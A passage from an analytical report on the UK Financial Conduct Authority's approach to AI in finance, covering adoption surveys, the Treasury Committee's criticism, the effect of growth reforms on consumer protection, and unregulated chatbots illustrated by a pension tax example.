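The paper introduces no new requirements, but the rules behind its examples are binding, and the paper gives firms a better idea of what the FCA expects. A lender that had never compared results between groups would now find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably, because the FCA has publicly described such testing.

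The FCA followed this on 24 November with a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). It sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or offer agentic AI products in the sector. These expectations are not rules either, but they indicate how the FCA may apply rules that already bind authorised firms. The FCA has less power over technology companies it does not authorise, and may have to rely more on persuasion with them.

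### Evidence on adoption and growth

AI use has risen since the FCA began these programmes. In the latest Bank of England and FCA survey of firms, published on 26 October 2026, 86% of respondents were using AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned against comparing the years directly because the survey's respondents and scope had changed, as DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

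Even if the figures are accurate, they are poor evidence that the FCA caused the increase. Adoption rose by 17 percentage points in the two years before the 2024 survey and by 11 points in the two years after it, though some slowdown is natural when most firms already use a technology. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), published five months before Rusu announced AI Live Testing, reported that a further 10% of firms planned to adopt AI within three years, which would have taken the total to 85%. Firms reached roughly that level about a year early, while AI models were improving quickly. AI Live Testing had 15 participants, so it can have had little direct effect on the total.

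A better test would be whether firms now use AI more with customers, since Rusu had said AI Live Testing should help to close that gap. In the 2026 survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents. Four in five had deployed agents, most commonly for office productivity and coding. 16% used them to communicate automatically with customers, which would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans for the coming year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

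This caution may be sensible, because a firm that cannot tell whether its AI is still working properly has good reason to keep it away from customers' money, even if the regulator encourages its use. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

The FCA is still trying to spread what early adopters have learned. On 19 November 2026 it launched a platform of real-world examples of AI in finance to help firms identify trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). The platform could reach far more firms than the testing services, but it is too new to have affected the adoption figures.

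There is even less evidence about growth. The Mills Review cites a Lloyds survey in which 59% of institutions said AI had improved their productivity. That suggests AI is useful to many firms, but it does not show how many would not have used it without the FCA's help. To estimate that, the FCA could compare the firms it accepted for testing with similar applicants it rejected. The Supercharged Sandbox alone had 109 unsuccessful applications, which should provide enough rejected firms to begin.

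## Has the push for growth weakened consumer protection on AI?

Critics say the FCA now tolerates more harm, that it has been slow to deal with AI, that the growth reforms are loosening the general rules it relies on, and that those rules do not cover chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots are the clearest gap in protection, but that gap comes from limits on the FCA's powers that predate the push for growth. The reforms are more directly linked to growth, and the most worrying one for AI is a possible change to what the Ombudsman can consider.

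### Does the FCA accept more harm?

The FCA has more or less said that the push for growth weakens consumer protection. Six days after writing to the Prime Minister in January 2025, Rathi warned that "one or two things are going to go wrong" and asked whether there was "acceptance of that", according to *Acceptable levels of consumer harm*, by the lawyer Damien O'Malley (2025). Rathi was talking about mortgages, where looser lending rules might lead to more defaults and repossessions.

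Criminals can use AI to clone a relative's voice or imitate a bank's staff, and O'Malley also argued that the FCA's promise to add no AI regulations could leave people more exposed to such fraud. This is a weak objection to the promise, because fraudsters would ignore an FCA rule on AI. Customers' protection depends more on how well banks spot suspicious payments and whether they refund victims.

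James Daley (2026) of the consumer group Fairer Finance argued more broadly, in *Why the new chancellor must rebalance growth and consumer protection*, that Healey should "re-empower the FCA" so that the Consumer Duty could reach its full potential. That puts much of the responsibility on ministers. Daley also thought that customers had gained a lot over 25 years, that mis-selling scandals had become much less common, and that the car finance scandal would probably be the last big one of this era.

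If Daley is right about the scandals, the FCA is taking more risk from a fairly strong starting point. But scandals take a long time to surface. The car finance scandal, over commission that lenders paid to dealers, involves loans from as far back as 2007. If an AI model began overcharging some borrowers in 2025, the public might not hear about it for years.

The FCA argues that caution also hurts people. Mills pointed out that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, just 30% have life or income protection insurance, and around 900,000 people have no bank account. AI could make advice much cheaper. These figures show how many people might benefit, but not whether regulation is stopping them. Someone may have no life insurance because they cannot afford it or have no dependants.

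There are also signs that the FCA is watching firms' use of AI more closely. Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Rusu criticised firms in October 2026 for building tools that had no defined purpose, excluded vulnerable customers or could do less than the firms claimed. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, more than 200 firms had failings, and lawyers expected supervision and enforcement to follow. A crackdown would be evidence against the idea that the FCA has become indifferent to harm from AI. So far, though, it is only a prediction, and the failings arose while the FCA was encouraging firms to adopt AI.

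### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) appeared on 20 January 2026. The Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It made three main recommendations, which the law firm Linklaters summarised:

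- The FCA should publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI.
- The FCA and the Bank should run stress tests specific to AI. They might ask, for example, how a bank would cope if many firms' trading models all sold the same bonds at once.
- The Treasury should bring the major AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime before the end of the year.

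The Committee complained about slowness. None of these recommendations would change the secondary objective or make ministers stop pressing for growth. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called firms "understandably eager" to use AI to gain an edge in a sector that has to compete globally, according to MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*.

The push for growth may still have contributed to the delay. Even without pressure from ministers, the FCA would have been cautious about writing new rules. But its July 2025 promise to Reeves made it harder to justify issuing guidance, which both banks and the Consumer Panel had wanted.

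All three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" label in replies that the Committee published on 16 April 2026. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost. The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered firms' use of AI, and pointed to its supervision, sandboxes and live testing.

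The Treasury and the regulators gave the Treasury Committee some of what it wanted. The Treasury was gathering evidence on technology suppliers and expected to make its first decisions on which to designate during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July, the government's AI Adoption Plan still recommended that the authorities assess those suppliers. The Bank of England was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to find out when the agents might act alike and worsen a crisis. The simulations could help regulators design a stress test, but would not show whether a particular bank could survive the crisis.

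The FCA promised more guidance after the Committee's report and published its paper on good and poor practice on 19 October, more than two months before the deadline. The paper covers both subjects the Committee had named, consumer protection and accountability, but it is doubtful whether it is "comprehensive and practical". David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to clarify what the FCA expects.

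The Committee had wanted a clearer explanation of who in a firm should be accountable for harm caused through AI. In its paper, the FCA tells firms to be clear about who is responsible, but leaves them to work out much of the answer themselves. For example, a bank's chief risk officer may be accountable for a loan model that the bank bought from a supplier and cannot inspect. An officer in that position would benefit from knowing how much testing would count as "reasonable steps". The FCA met the Committee's deadline but probably fulfilled only part of its request.

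### Firms that want clearer rules

Many firms worry instead that uncertainty about the rules makes them too cautious. Firms welcomed the FCA's promise not to write AI rules but found it hard to work out how existing rules apply in new situations, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

The industry disagrees on the remedy. The lobby group TheCityUK told the Mills Review in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime, especially where firms depend on technology companies that the FCA does not regulate. Some wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

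Linklaters explained that firms might be wary of new AI guidelines because they would in effect have to treat them as rules, on top of the lengthy rules and guidance they already follow. The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, also saw no need for AI-specific regulation. In CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*, it welcomed the Committee's report but argued that good governance could deal with the risks.

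The FCA faces an awkward choice between precise guidance and loose examples. Precise guidance would give firms more certainty and customers something definite to rely on, but firms would have to change their systems to match it. Loose examples cost firms less but give them less information. The October paper is closer to loose examples and, unsurprisingly, a lawyer who advises firms found it unhelpful.

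It is hard to tell how much uncertainty about the rules holds firms back, because some of their reluctance to use AI with customers may come from sensible doubts about whether it works. Clearer guidance would help test this. If firms still keep AI away from customers after the FCA answers their questions, the rules were probably not the main obstacle.

### Changes to the rules the FCA relies on

The growth reforms could weaken protection from AI, even though few of them mention it, because the FCA has no separate AI rules. A small cut to the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers regime or the Ombudsman's powers could therefore matter more for AI than for mortgages, which also have detailed rules of their own.

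O'Malley made part of this argument in January 2025. The FCA had just offered to drop the requirement for a Consumer Duty "board champion", a director who makes sure the board regularly discusses the Duty. The role was only 18 months old, and O'Malley feared that firms would return to old habits without it. Daley's call to restore the FCA's power and make fuller use of the Duty suggests a similar concern.

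The loss of the champion is modest. The board must still review customers' outcomes every year, but that may be too slow for AI. If a supplier updates a loan model in February and it starts rejecting good applicants, a board that looks at the results in December will be ten months late. A champion might raise the problem sooner, but the managers who monitor the model should do so too. The other planned changes to the Duty mainly help wholesale firms.

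The changes to the Senior Managers regime are also less drastic than the promise to halve its burden suggests. An executive would still be accountable for the loan model, and regulators could presumably still create the certification requirement for AI they considered in 2022.

Accountability is nevertheless becoming harder to enforce, mostly for reasons unrelated to the reforms. Mills warned that responsibility is harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. Many firms were still working out how to comply with the regime as they automated more. This is a poor time to have fewer people checking, even if each reform is reasonable by itself.

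Customers could lose most if the Ombudsman could no longer consider the Consumer Duty, the change the FCA opposed in its dispute with the Treasury. A rejected borrower might then have no specific rule to cite, and the lender would win the case.

The growth reforms have weakened some consumer safeguards around AI but kept the main ones. Excluding the Duty would weaken protection much more. The dispute also shows that the FCA does not automatically accept ministers' proposals for growth.

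### Chatbots outside the rules

Suppose a 60-year-old woman in England earns £30,000 a year and has £60,000 in a pension. She asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to withdraw it all at once. The chatbot replies that she should, because the money is tax-free.

Only a quarter of the withdrawal is tax-free. The other £45,000 counts as income, and when she adds it to her salary in a single year, more than half of it falls into the 40% tax band. She owes about £13,900. If she had withdrawn the money in equal parts over three years, she would have stayed in the 20% band and paid £9,000, so the bad advice has cost her nearly £5,000.

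If an authorised adviser had told her the same thing, the adviser's firm would have broken FCA rules. Advice on a pension must suit the customer, and an unnecessary tax bill is a foreseeable harm under the Consumer Duty. The firm would still have broken the rules if the adviser had copied the answer from an AI tool, because firms remain responsible for AI services they buy.

She could complain to the firm, which would have to follow the FCA's complaint-handling rules. Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* lists these among the rules that matter for firms using AI. If the firm's reply did not satisfy her, she could go to the Ombudsman for free, and the Ombudsman could order the firm to compensate her for her loss. Mondaq's *The FCA's AI update integrating the UK government's 5 principles* notes that the FCA mentions the Ombudsman as a route for people harmed by a firm's AI.

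| | Authorised adviser | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| FCA rules on the advice | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty | None |
| Where she can complain | The firm, then the Ombudsman | The chatbot's provider, then the courts |
| If the business has failed | The Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay, up to a limit | No compensation scheme |

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes users of general-purpose tools as having no "consumer protection, recourse, or redress". That is a slight exaggeration, since a user could try to sue the provider under general law. But a lawsuit over £5,000, for example, would be slow and uncertain, and the provider would probably point to a warning in its terms of use.

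The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes. A general-purpose chatbot and a financial advice tool could therefore give a consumer the same answer about their pension, but only the advice tool would need to be run by an authorised firm.

In the Mills Review's consumer survey, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse if a general-purpose AI tool gave them advice about investment options. Around 26% trusted such tools for financial advice.

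The FCA also surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 in July who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. EconoTimes reported that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, while Grice reported that 40% of young investors thought chatbots were regulated. The survey did not include older people with pensions, who may use chatbots less but often have more money at stake.

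The Mills Review and the AI Adoption Plan both called for a review of the regulatory perimeter, but the plan deliberately left open what new rules should look like. The plan's voluntary label would at least help customers tell regulated AI services from unregulated ones.

In July the FCA was considering whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under regulatory oversight, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. In October it took a milder approach when Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, without setting a deadline.

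A good disclaimer might have persuaded the woman to check the tax rules before withdrawing her pension, but it would not help her get her money back. The FCA welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but that law mainly deals with illegal content and harm to children, so it would probably not cover an unintentional error about tax.

The push for growth did not create this gap, and the FCA cannot close it alone, because ministers and Parliament decide which activities need authorisation. Full regulation could also backfire. Few people use traditional advice, so if chatbot companies responded by refusing all questions about pensions, many would have nobody else to ask. A lighter option would be to make providers test their answers on basic facts such as tax, and give users a free way to complain.

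Growth is not a clear argument against setting rules for chatbots. The plan noted that general-purpose chatbots give people budgeting and investment tips that their banks cannot, because banks face strict duties and liability. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to want rules for chatbots, or looser rules for themselves. A government seeking growth could choose either, but only rules for chatbots would give the woman with the pension more protection.
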